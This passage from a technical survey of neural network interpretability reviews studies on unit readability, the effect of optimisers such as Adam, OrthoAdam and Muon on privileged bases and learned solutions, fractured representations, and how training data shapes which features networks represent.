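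Averages over a whole network can also hide differences between its layers. In both CLIP networks, later layers were clearly more interpretable than earlier ones, but this trend was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large data sets may make later layers more interpretable and earlier ones less so.

The harder versions of the task, which used less extreme images, tested only ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart. Scores fell steeply for both, so training on 400 times as much data did not give people a robust understanding of CLIP's units. The study did not test the other seven networks on these images, so it can't show whether all nine would keep the same ranking.

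### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change that people may not notice but that makes a network misclassify it. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify such images correctly by including them in training. In earlier work, Engstrom and colleagues (2019) and others argued that adversarial training also makes a network's features easier to visualise.

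To visualise a unit, researchers usually start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase the unit's activation. In an ordinary network, this can produce noisy patterns that strongly activate the unit but mean little to people. Researchers normally reduce this noise by shifting and rotating the image as they adjust it. A robust network responds less to noisy patterns, so its visualisations should be more coherent.

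Zimmermann and colleagues confirmed part of this claim. With synthetic references, people did substantially better on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and significantly better than on any other network except GoogLeNet. But photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the adversarially trained network, which had no practically relevant advantage when people were shown photographs.

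Adversarial training therefore seems to improve the synthetic images more than it improves the interpretability of the units themselves. If the units responded to simpler or more familiar properties, they should also have been easier to interpret from photographs. The result for synthetic images also depends on how researchers make them. Earlier methods used settings tuned for GoogLeNet, so Zimmermann and colleagues automatically adjusted the most important settings for each unit to make the comparison fairer.

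### Why the two studies rank architectures differently

ResNet and DenseNet have many more concept detectors than GoogLeNet, but people find their units no easier to interpret. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over units, so the two measures can rank the same networks differently. Suppose a layer in one network has 256 units, of which 100 are readable and cover 60 concepts, and a layer in another has 2,048 units, of which 400 are readable and cover 200 concepts. The second covers more than three times as many concepts, but only 20% of its units are readable, compared with 39% in the first.

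The two studies also examined different layers. The detector counts come from the last convolutional layer, where units for objects are most common. In AlexNet, for example, people assigned objects to 114 of the 194 interpretable units in the last convolutional layer but to only 2 of the 57 in the first. The human study sampled units from layers throughout each network. An architecture with an unusually readable last layer could therefore rank high on detector counts but be average in the human study.

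A unit counts as a detector only if its concept has a label in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of a missing concept, and say a unit for the leg of a wooden stool might match the label "chair" too poorly to count. People can recognise a visual pattern in the reference images without having a name for it. If architectures differ in how many of their concepts lack labels, the two measures will rank them differently.

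The studies also used different versions of the architectures, such as ResNet-152 and ResNet-50, and Bau and colleagues' study predates ConvNeXt and vision transformers.

### An automated test of 835 networks

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a program instead of human participants to score the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that a human study of this size would cost over a billion dollars.

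The program uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity tuned to match human judgements. For each new image q, it calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating reference images and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call this difference Δ(q). If q⁺ is the new image that activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

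p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The researchers set the constant α using 5% of the human-rated units. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of images.

The automated scores correlated with the human scores at 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human scores limits the possible correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in GoogLeNet and in a ResNet-50. In a new experiment with 236 people, the units predicted to be easy scored significantly higher than random ones, and those predicted to be hard scored significantly lower.

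In the automated study, the networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Because the study covered all but the first and last layers of each network, this result removes one doubt about the human study, which had sampled GoogLeNet's units only from the ends of its main blocks. The networks differed mostly in their least interpretable units, since the best units scored about 0.95 in almost every network. Some networks had a separate group of units that scored only slightly above chance.

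More accurate networks tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of roughly −0.5, so accuracy accounted for about a quarter of the variation in readability. Bau and colleagues, by contrast, had found that networks with more object detectors tended to be more accurate on new tasks. However, their supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, so this relation may mostly reflect the difference between those two kinds of training.

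The automated study also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over ImageNet. The network's average score was above chance before training, rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, and then declined as accuracy improved. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between networks because the architecture and data stayed the same. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest the network first learns simple features, such as blue areas that make a fish more likely, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise. If they are right, some of the decline in interpretability comes from the complexity of the features, not just from how many share each unit.

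Differences between layers were more complicated:

- Linear layers scored highest on average, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and layer normalisation (which rescales all the activations for one input together). The differences were small. They compare layers of different types, so they do not show what happens when a designer adds batch normalisation to a network.
- Scores started high, fell over the first fifth of a network, rose through most of the rest and dropped again near the end.
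- Relatively wide convolutional and linear layers scored higher, which fits the idea that wide layers need less superposition. The correlation was 0.94, but it came from five averages that each combined many layers, and width may be related to depth. Batch normalisation layers showed only a weak trend.

A small experiment with sparse autoencoders gives some idea of how much the scores depend on the choice of axes. In one ResNet-50 layer with an average score of 0.854, the latents of an autoencoder with ten times as many units scored up to 0.922. Autoencoders brought no clear improvement in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912. The ResNet layer may therefore have contained readable features that were not aligned with its units, but the earlier tests with random autoencoders give reason for caution about such scores.

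The automated test also uses the most extreme images, so it shares the weaknesses of the easy human task.

### Similarity to human judgements

A network can also be human-like in which images it represents as similar. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared networks with 1.46 million human choices, in each of which a participant saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. For a network, the two images whose activations have the highest cosine similarity form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time, and the best possible score is about 67% because people disagree with each other.

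Architecture and size had essentially no effect on how closely networks matched people, while the training objective and data had a much larger effect. ImageNet accuracy was almost unrelated to this match, with a correlation of 0.10. In controlled comparisons, ResNet-50s trained with different objectives but otherwise identical settings differed substantially in how closely they matched people, whereas different architectures trained with the same objective scored about the same.

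Among self-supervised networks, those trained both to match altered copies of the same image and to distinguish different images did better than those trained only to match copies. Two older methods did worst, one of them the puzzle task that Bau and colleagues had also tested.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear transformation to each network's activations to make its choices more like people's. After this change, networks trained on captioned images or on a very large labelled collection did best, at 60–61.5%. The networks trained on captioned images had seen between 400 million and 6.6 billion of them, but the number made little difference, so more data alone seems unlikely to close the remaining gap. More varied data did not always help either, since networks trained on EcoSet, which was designed to match human perception better, did worse than those trained on ImageNet.

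Later work used 4.7 million choices to improve the networks. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) notes that the three images in each set are usually very different, so fitting a transformation to these choices emphasises broad categories over fine distinctions. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), adding an objective that preserves the network's original fine distinctions improved the match with human judgments and performance on other vision tasks.

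None of this shows that the units became easier to interpret. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two activation vectors, which stays the same when both undergo the same rotation. The rotated AlexNet lost 80% of its distinct detectors, but it would still make the same odd-one-out choices.

A network can also have monosemantic units and still disagree with a person about which object is the odd one out. In the earlier example, one unit represents colour and the other represents shape, so a red square is (1, 1), a red circle is (1, −1) and a blue square is (−1, 1). Tripling the colour unit's activations makes the two red objects the most similar pair, so the blue square is the odd one out. Tripling the shape unit's activations instead makes the two squares the most similar pair, so the red circle is the odd one out. Both units are monosemantic in either case, but at most one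 version can agree with a given person's choice.

### Published networks differ in many ways at once

GoogLeNet's high ranking doesn't show that its architecture makes units readable, because GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt differ in how they were trained as well as in size, normalisation and activation function. The CLIP networks differ from their ImageNet counterparts in training objective and in the amount and kind of data. If captions made units more readable and uncurated images made them less so, the two effects could cancel out.

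Testing more networks makes the averages more precise but does not remove this problem. Many of the 835 networks are closely related, so their results are not independent. Newer networks also tend to be more accurate and to share design choices, such as layer normalisation, so the correlation between accuracy and readability may partly reflect those choices. Differences in design cannot explain the decline in readability during the training of a single ResNet-50, but that result comes from one architecture and one training recipe.

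Some comparisons within these studies are more informative because fewer things vary. The ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s share an architecture, as do the AlexNets trained with and without batch normalisation. The 835 networks include at least a dozen versions of ResNet-50, so differences between those versions' scores must come from something other than the architecture. But their training recipes often differ in several respects, such as training length, regularisation and how the images are altered, so identifying the cause would require training new networks that differ in only one respect.

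## Experiments that change the training algorithm

An experiment can keep the architecture and data fixed and change only the optimiser. The toy experiments showed that the learning rate and initial biases can determine how many units are monosemantic. The choice of optimiser could also matter, because some optimisers treat a layer's axes differently from other directions, and two optimisers can reach different solutions with the same loss.

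### How Adam favours some axes

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes with that weight. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, also adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It keeps a running average m of the weight's gradient g and a running average v of g², and changes the weight by

−η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. At the first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so the change is −η g/|g|. Every weight moves by the same amount, η, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient.

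Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign, gradient descent moves along (3, 1) and Adam moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, as in the example of coloured shapes, the new coordinates are the difference and the sum of the old ones, each divided by √2. The gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Gradient descent steps along it, and rotating that step back gives (3, 1) again. Adam steps along (1, 1), which becomes (1.41, 0) after rotating back. Adam therefore moves both weights equally when it runs in the original axes but only the first weight when it runs in the rotated axes, although the loss is the same function.

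Rotating a layer's activations also rotates the weights that produce them and those weights' gradients. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution, every rotation of them is equally likely, and under gradient descent every rotation of the trained layer is also equally likely, unless the architecture singles out some axes. This argument fails under Adam, so some structure may align with the axes in which the computer stores the weights, though the argument does not predict what that structure will be.

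### Outlier coordinates in transformers

Most layers have an activation function that already favors certain axes, which makes any extra effect of Adam hard to see. Such an effect is easier to see in a transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds its results to. Layers read from and write to the stream through linear weights, which could undo any rotation of it, so its individual coordinates should have no special role.

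Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers certain coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any others. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer of that model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had an absolute value above 6 at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

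They also measured kurtosis, which doesn't require a threshold. It is the average fourth power of the coordinates' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme values raise it sharply. If 999 coordinates come from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and one more equals 20, the kurtosis is about 83. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore shows that some axes are special. The model's layers had very high kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the activations.

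Elhage and colleagues tested two other possible causes before attributing the effect to Adam. The first was layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. They replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. The new model performed just as well, but its kurtosis was, if anything, higher.

The second was rounding error. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating all the weights of a trained model changed its loss less than changing the random seed did.

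The most informative experiment inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers during training. This does not change which functions the network can compute, but it separates the stream's axes from the axes of the layers' weights. The models performed as well as those without rotations. When every layer had the same rotation, the kurtosis was 3 along the stream's axes but high along the axes of the layers' weights. When every connection had a different rotation, the outliers nearly disappeared along both sets of axes. The outliers therefore seem to build up when many layers share axes, and the network does not need them to perform well.

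Adam was the most likely remaining cause of the privileged basis, but this study did not train a model with another optimiser. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and found that the residual stream had no privileged basis when SGD replaced Adam.

### Training with rotated gradients

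*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares more optimisers and introduces OrthoAdam, which was designed to remove the outliers. OrthoAdam applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, calculates Adam's averages and step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. In the example above, OrthoAdam's first step would be (1.41, 0) if its rotation were 45 degrees.

The table shows results for language models with 130 million parameters and the same architecture. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

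| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (like Adam, but without averaging the gradient itself) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum (a running average of the gradient) | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The two SGD models trained eight times longer than the others, so the table doesn't compare perplexity fairly. The extra training makes the kurtosis results more convincing, because outliers had more time to develop and still hardly appeared. OrthoAdam is the best evidence that Adam's choice of axes matters, because it performs similarly to Adam and also uses separate step sizes, but calculates those step sizes along different axes.

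However, Kaul and colleagues found that OrthoAdam removed the outliers only in combination with two changes to the architecture. One was a normalisation step with a single learned factor for all coordinates. The other was a change to attention, the mechanism by which a token collects information from earlier tokens. The weights on those tokens normally add up to 1, but the modified version lets them add up to less, so they can all be negligible if no token is relevant. With the usual attention restored, the kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose from 3 to 323. With the modified attention but a separate normalisation factor for each coordinate, it was 381 under OrthoAdam and 230 under Adam.

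Adam can therefore cause outliers, but so can parts of the architecture. The effect of normalisation is easy to explain, because it scales each coordinate by a separate factor. The effect of attention is harder to explain, because attention reads the residual stream through linear weights, which don't directly favour the stream's axes. In a model with the Llama 2 design, the kurtosis of tokens after the first was about 170 with either Adam or OrthoAdam. Combining OrthoAdam with the modified attention lowered it to 6.9.

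The combination also worked in a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters, where it reduced the kurtosis of those later tokens from 352 to 3.0 with almost the same perplexity. Rounding weights to save memory does less damage to models without outliers. Rounding to four bits raised the perplexity of the standard 1.4-billion-parameter model from about 13 to about 3,600, but barely changed that of the modified one.

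### Special axes need not be readable

An outlier coordinate is easy to find but may have no meaning that a person could recognise. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are outliers whatever the input, and suspect that they are a by-product of the optimiser and do not represent any feature. A coordinate that equals 20 for every token gives no information about which token the model is processing. It would be strong evidence of a privileged basis if measured by kurtosis, but would contribute nothing to any disentanglement score based on mutual information.

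Removing the outliers doesn't make the remaining coordinates readable. If a layer represents its features along random directions, each coordinate mixes many of them, which gives a kurtosis near 3. Researchers would then need a sparse autoencoder or a similar method to find the features.

These experiments also provide little evidence about units with an activation function, which have a privileged basis whichever optimiser trains them. SGD could still make some of these units monosemantic. Testing whether it produces more or fewer monosemantic units than Adam would require one of the interpretability measures described earlier.

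### Different optimisers, different solutions

Optimisers can also affect what a network learns, regardless of which axes it uses. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested nine optimisers on a task with many perfect solutions. The model is the product of two matrices, UVᵀ. Multiplying both U and V on the right by a rotation matrix Q leaves the product unchanged because QQᵀ is the identity matrix.

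The task was to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3, so every row is a mixture of the same three patterns. The model received roughly 460 random measurements of the matrix, far fewer than its 1,600 entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements exactly. The recovery error is the distance between the learned matrix and the hidden one, divided by the norm of the hidden matrix.

Four of the optimisers commute with rotation: gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam that uses one shared step size for all weights. The other five, including ordinary Adam, rescale individual weights or use the signs of their gradients. At each optimiser's best learning rate, the error was at most 0.313 in every run of the first group and at least 0.337 in every run of the second. The average error was 0.57 for ordinary Adam and 0.20 for the shared-step version. Singh also measured effective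 rank, which estimates how many directions contribute substantially to a matrix. The effective rank was 14.5 for ordinary Adam and 5.4 for the shared-step version, while the true rank was 3.

A further experiment suggests that rotation behaviour only partly determines the solution. Singh tested a version of Adam that uses a separate step size for each row of U and V. This version commutes with rotation, yet its error of 0.46 closes only about 30% of the gap between Adam and the shared-step version. Singh attributes the rest of the gap to the unequal step sizes. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first because each pattern grows in proportion to its current strength. Adam takes relatively large steps even where gradients are small, so weak patterns grow early too.

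On larger matrices, Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes tested, and a sign-based optimiser recovered the hidden matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decreased slowly enough. Commuting with rotation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the simple solution.

Singh then looked for the same behaviour in a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 47 (keeping only the remainder after division by 47). Each attention head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so rotating both matrices together leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Singh trained pairs of networks that initially differed only by such a rotation, using the same data in the same order. In control pairs, both networks had the same rotation, but their initial weights differed by random amounts of about 10⁻⁷.

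Under SGD, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the control pairs. Under Adam, the rotated pairs differed about 10,000 times as much as the control pairs after a single step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. So two networks that initially behaved identically learned different attention patterns because of a choice of axes that has no effect on the loss. Training also changed the attention heads along more directions under Adam, with an average effective rank of 17.1, compared with 12.3 under SGD.

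In a separate test on filling in missing measurements in satellite and aerial images, Adam and gradient descent still reached different solutions when the steps were smaller. Singh compared the solution matrices at the same training loss. At every learning rate tested, the distance between Adam's solution and gradient descent's was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between the solutions of two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates.

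A lower rank might make a network easier to study because there are fewer directions to explain. But each direction could still mix several properties, and a network that has missed some features would also have a low rank.

### Muon, Adam and SGD on the same data

Muon is a newer optimiser that several developers have used for large language models. It treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and Muon sets all the nonzero singular values to 1. The following gradient shows how this differs from Adam:

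| Optimiser | First row of the step | Second row of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Adam, first step | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Muon | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

This gradient has a singular value of 4 for the sum of the two inputs and 2 for their difference. Muon's step gives both the same strength. Adam's step contains only the sum, because all four entries of the gradient have the same sign. Rotating the gradient rotates Muon's step in the same way, so Muon has no built-in bias toward individual coordinates.

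In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers on ImageNet with each of Muon, Adam and SGD: a ResNet-18 (11 million parameters, 100 passes over the data) and a vision transformer (22 million parameters, 300 passes). They also trained language models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on web text, using only Muon and Adam because SGD trains such models poorly. Each optimiser had the same training budget and the same procedure for choosing its settings.

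The networks trained with Muon performed better on corrupted images and text. They also did better on new tasks, whether the researchers trained only a linear classifier on a frozen image network or continued training an entire language model. At nearly every layer, a linear classifier separated the correct answer from the alternatives by a wider margin. The hidden activations also had a higher effective rank than with Adam or SGD, meaning that information was spread more evenly across directions.

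This does not necessarily contradict Singh's result that Muon finds simpler solutions than Adam, because the two studies measured different things. Singh's main test compared the learned matrix with a hidden matrix of rank 3 that the optimiser had to recover. When Singh added many weak patterns to the hidden matrix, gradient descent did better than Muon once the patterns made up about 4% of the matrix's squared size. Photographs and text probably contain many weak patterns, so a higher effective rank may reflect features that the other optimisers learned poorly.

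Ruan and colleagues compared the trained networks at equal training length, not equal loss. Muon often trains faster, so its networks may have better features partly because they have learned more. They proved that Muon has an advantage at equal loss, but only for a simplified one-layer classifier.

Neither study measured interpretability directly. Singh measured recovery, rank and the distance between solutions, while Ruan and colleagues measured robustness, transfer, margins and rank. Rotating a layer would leave its effective rank unchanged, and a linear classifier could adapt to the rotation, so these measures cannot show whether single units are readable. A more direct test would be to train several ResNet-18s with each optimiser to the same loss and use the human prediction task to compare their units.

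### Evolved and trained networks with the same output

Adam, Muon and SGD all reduce the loss on a fixed objective step by step. The comparison of skull networks described earlier involves a much larger change to the training process than switching between these optimisers. Kumar and colleagues use it to argue for their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce badly organised representations even when performance is excellent.

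A representation is fractured if it handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms. For example, a network might draw the left and right halves of a symmetrical face with unrelated sets of weights. A representation is entangled if properties that should be independent affect each other, so that changing a person's hair colour, for instance, also changes the plants in the background. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent properties separate. Factoring resembles disentanglement, but it concerns the mechanisms throughout a network as well as the coordinates of one layer.

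Besides the skull, the comparison covered a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder. The evolved networks had irregular wiring, and all three attempts to reproduce the skull by training that wiring with SGD failed. The researchers therefore rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. Starting from new random weights, SGD easily reproduced the pictures with this layered architecture in 100,000 steps. The architecture did not prevent SGD from finding the better organised solution, because the evolved network's weights are one of the settings SGD could have reached.

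The researchers judged all three pairs of networks by displaying each unit's activations as a picture and by changing single weights. The evolved skull network contains only 24 distinct patterns, because many of its units pass on a pattern from an earlier unit. The SGD network has far more, including fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. In the evolved apple network, early units represent the stem and body separately, while the SGD network mixes them.

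Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side and leaves everything else the same. In the version trained with SGD, a single weight affects both the apple's size and its stem.

The researchers tested whether the SGD skull network was well organised along other axes by redrawing its activations along their principal components, but these looked only slightly tidier. When they changed groups of weights along random directions, so that the result did not depend on the choice of axes, the evolved network still produced meaningful variations and the SGD network still produced distortions. SGD networks with only ReLU units were disorganised too, so the disorganisation does not require the evolved networks' unusual mixture of activation functions, such as sines and Gaussians.

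### Objections to the comparison

The networks are tiny, and the researchers examined only three pictures in detail. They judged the organisation by eye, without a numerical score or judges who did not know which network was which. They also chose which weight changes to show in the paper, although they tried to show both kinds of network at their best and published the full set.

The choice of pictures also favours the evolved networks. Picbreeder's users kept images that they found appealing, and people tend to like symmetry. The three networks are successes selected from a space of possible images that are mostly shapeless blobs. SGD had to reproduce the evolved network's image, including the slight asymmetries in the skull, whereas the evolved network had no target image to match.

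The searches differed in too many ways to identify a cause. Besides the human selection and the lack of a fixed target mentioned earlier, there were three other differences:

- Intermediate images shaped the result. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before there was a skull, and later networks inherited it.
- The evolutionary algorithm started with small networks and gradually added units and connections. The evolved network therefore has fewer connections than the layered network that SGD trained.
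- The evolutionary algorithm changed the weights by random mutation without calculating any gradients.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge many of these differences and do not claim that SGD must produce fractured representations. They cite an experiment in which Woolley and Stanley (2011) used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human selection. The resulting networks had many more units and connections, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the difference between evolution and gradient descent. But a larger network is not necessarily a fractured one, and removing the human users also removed their preference for symmetry. Another useful experiment would be to train the layered network with SGD on the skull's ancestors in order, which would add only the intermediate steps and keep the same optimiser.

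The evidence that large models have the same problem is weaker. GPT-3 correctly counted a collection of pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but miscounted chickens, ducks and geese in all three. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different mechanisms for different objects, although a single mechanism that worked less reliably with some words could produce the same errors. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that its correct answers do not show whether it had learned one general method or many narrow ones.

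Studies of models' internal computations are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite work from 2024 on a transformer trained on the board game Othello. The transformer tracked the board with many narrow rules about particular squares. This fits the idea of fracture, but it does not show that a different training algorithm would have found general rules.

They also suggest that superposition and polysemantic units are likely consequences of fractured and entangled circuits. But the toy models showed that overlapping features can be the lowest-loss solution, so superposition does not necessarily mean that the search was flawed.

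### Follow-up experiments

A researcher can distinguish two networks with identical outputs by intervening on them, for example by changing single weights or training them further. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes fractured representations as ones that agree with better representations on observed data but behave differently under an intervention.

Lehman and Stanley studied forgetting by training networks further. In their simplest experiment, a network first learned the function |x|, which is symmetrical around zero. They then trained it only on positive inputs, first towards a different slope and then back to the original one, and repeated this cycle many times. They tested whether the network still gave the right answers for negative inputs.

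A well-organised network can represent the function k|x| as k[ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)], with a single slope k for both sides. Training it on positive inputs therefore changes both sides together, and training it back to the original slope restores both. Networks that learned the function from scratch forgot much more. In a similar test, so did networks trained with SGD to reproduce Picbreeder images.

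Forgetting may be better evidence of entanglement than of fracture. Suppose a network computes a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), with separate slopes for positive and negative inputs. This network is fractured because it represents the symmetry twice. But training on positive inputs never changes b, so the network's outputs on negative inputs stay the same. Forgetting requires some units to affect the outputs for both positive and negative inputs in ways that do not fit the symmetry.

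Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks to imitate the internal representations of the well-organised networks, which reduced forgetting. This is evidence that the organisation itself helps, since the new networks did not have the same evolutionary history.

Gradient descent can also find more regular representations without a well-organised network to copy. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) trained an autoencoder to reconstruct a network's activations while the network learned its task, and added a term to the network's loss that rewarded activations that were easy to reconstruct. Simple, repeated patterns are easier to compress, so this should discourage unrelated fragments. On the butterfly picture, the network gave nearly the same output as one trained with ordinary SGD, but its units followed the butterfly's shape and symmetry much more closely.

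They also tried the method on a transformer that learned division modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. In a typical run with weight decay, the transformer fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on new ones. The fastest version of the new method reduced the median number of steps by a factor of about 12 across eight seeds. Without weight decay, the reduction was more than a hundredfold. These figures exclude the compute used to train the autoencoder.

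These results weaken the suggestion that only an open-ended search can produce well-organised networks, but they are less informative about interpretability. Sheppard and colleagues judged the butterfly networks by eye, and faster grokking shows that a network generalises sooner, not that people can understand it more easily. The follow-ups are not independent of the original paper, because Lehman and Stanley co-wrote all three. Sheppard and colleagues propose trying the method on large language models, but judging the result would require a different measure, because no single picture can show how a language model's unit responds to every possible input.

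## Experiments that change the training data

The toy models showed that the frequency and correlation of features affect how a network arranges them, but most of those networks only copied their inputs. The comparison of Places with ImageNet used real photographs, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. Most experiments in this section fall between these extremes. Researchers generate or regroup the data, train the same architecture on each version and measure what each trained network represents.

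### Easy features can suppress more predictive ones

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated two sets of images whose shape, texture and colour they controlled. In the first set, each image shows a large letter made of many small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. In the second set, each image contains one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one property at a time.

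To find out what a network represented, researchers froze its weights and trained a linear classifier to predict a property from one layer's activations. This shows whether a linear classifier can recover the property from that layer, but not whether the network uses it.

Much of this information was available before training. A linear classifier could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. With the letter images, it could read both shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training made the target property easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. The other properties became harder to read, but the classifier still identified them with above-chance accuracy.

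When two properties predicted the label equally well, as when all triangles are red and all red objects are triangles, the networks mainly represented one of them. They represented colour more than shape, and shape more than texture. In AlexNet, shape was harder to read from some layers after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly. The networks suppressed a property that only partly predicted the label about as much as an irrelevant one, unless the correlation was very high.

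Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. They used lists of 32 binary numbers instead of images. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half of the list, while the hard feature in the second half required a nonlinear calculation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label 80% of the time. If the two features' errors are independent, the network would be most accurate if it followed the hard feature whenever they disagree, so relying more on the easy one lowers its accuracy.

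A classifier could reliably read the hard feature only from networks that used it, and more flexible classifiers did little better. A researcher studying the last hidden layer could therefore miss the most predictive feature in the data. The networks were trained on only 256 examples, which may have made the hard feature unusually difficult to learn.

### Equal roles, unequal representations

The features in those experiments competed to predict a single label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed this competition by giving each feature its own output. The features were statistically independent, and in most experiments training continued until the network predicted all of them almost perfectly on new examples.

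In the simplest experiment, a small fully connected network received a list of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. To measure how strongly a layer represented a feature, Lampinen and colleagues used linear regression to predict the layer's activations from the feature's value, then calculated the explained variance, as in the tests of sparse autoencoders.

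The easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the hard feature did, even though the network got both right every time. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

One possible reason for the gap is that networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. Another possible reason is that there are many ways to compute a hard feature, so a network might represent components of the computation instead of its result. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs. By this measure, a large gap remained when the network learned both features together, but it vanished when the network learned the hard one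 first. Together, the order of learning and the variety of possible representations seem to explain the gap.

Another experiment varied how often features appeared. The network learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in half the examples and the other in only 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more updates and so are learned earlier.

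Part of this difference comes from the measure itself. A feature that is present with probability p and shifts the activations by a distance d contributes a variance of p(1 − p)d², which is 0.25d² for a feature present half the time and 0.09d² for one present 10% of the time. So the rare feature would explain 36% as much variance as the common one even if the network separated the two values of each feature equally well.

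### What a ranking by variance misses

Suppose a layer represents an easy feature as +3 or −3 along one direction and a hard feature as +1 or −1 along a perpendicular direction, with each value equally common. The variances are 9 and 1, so a researcher who keeps only the first principal component retains 90% of the variance but loses the hard feature. The next layer can still read the hard feature perfectly by giving it a weight three times as large as the easy feature's. With ten easy features of the same strength, the hard feature's share of the variance falls to 1/91, or 1.1%.

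Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem in their trained networks. Keeping the top two principal components was enough for a network to output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance unless they kept at least four. With each additional easy feature, the hard feature appeared one component later.

They point out that sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because they are trained to reduce squared reconstruction error. In the numerical example, an autoencoder could explain 90% of the variance without representing the hard feature. The fully trained autoencoder in the earlier tests on Gemma-2-2B explained 85%, and an autoencoder with that score could easily be missing features.

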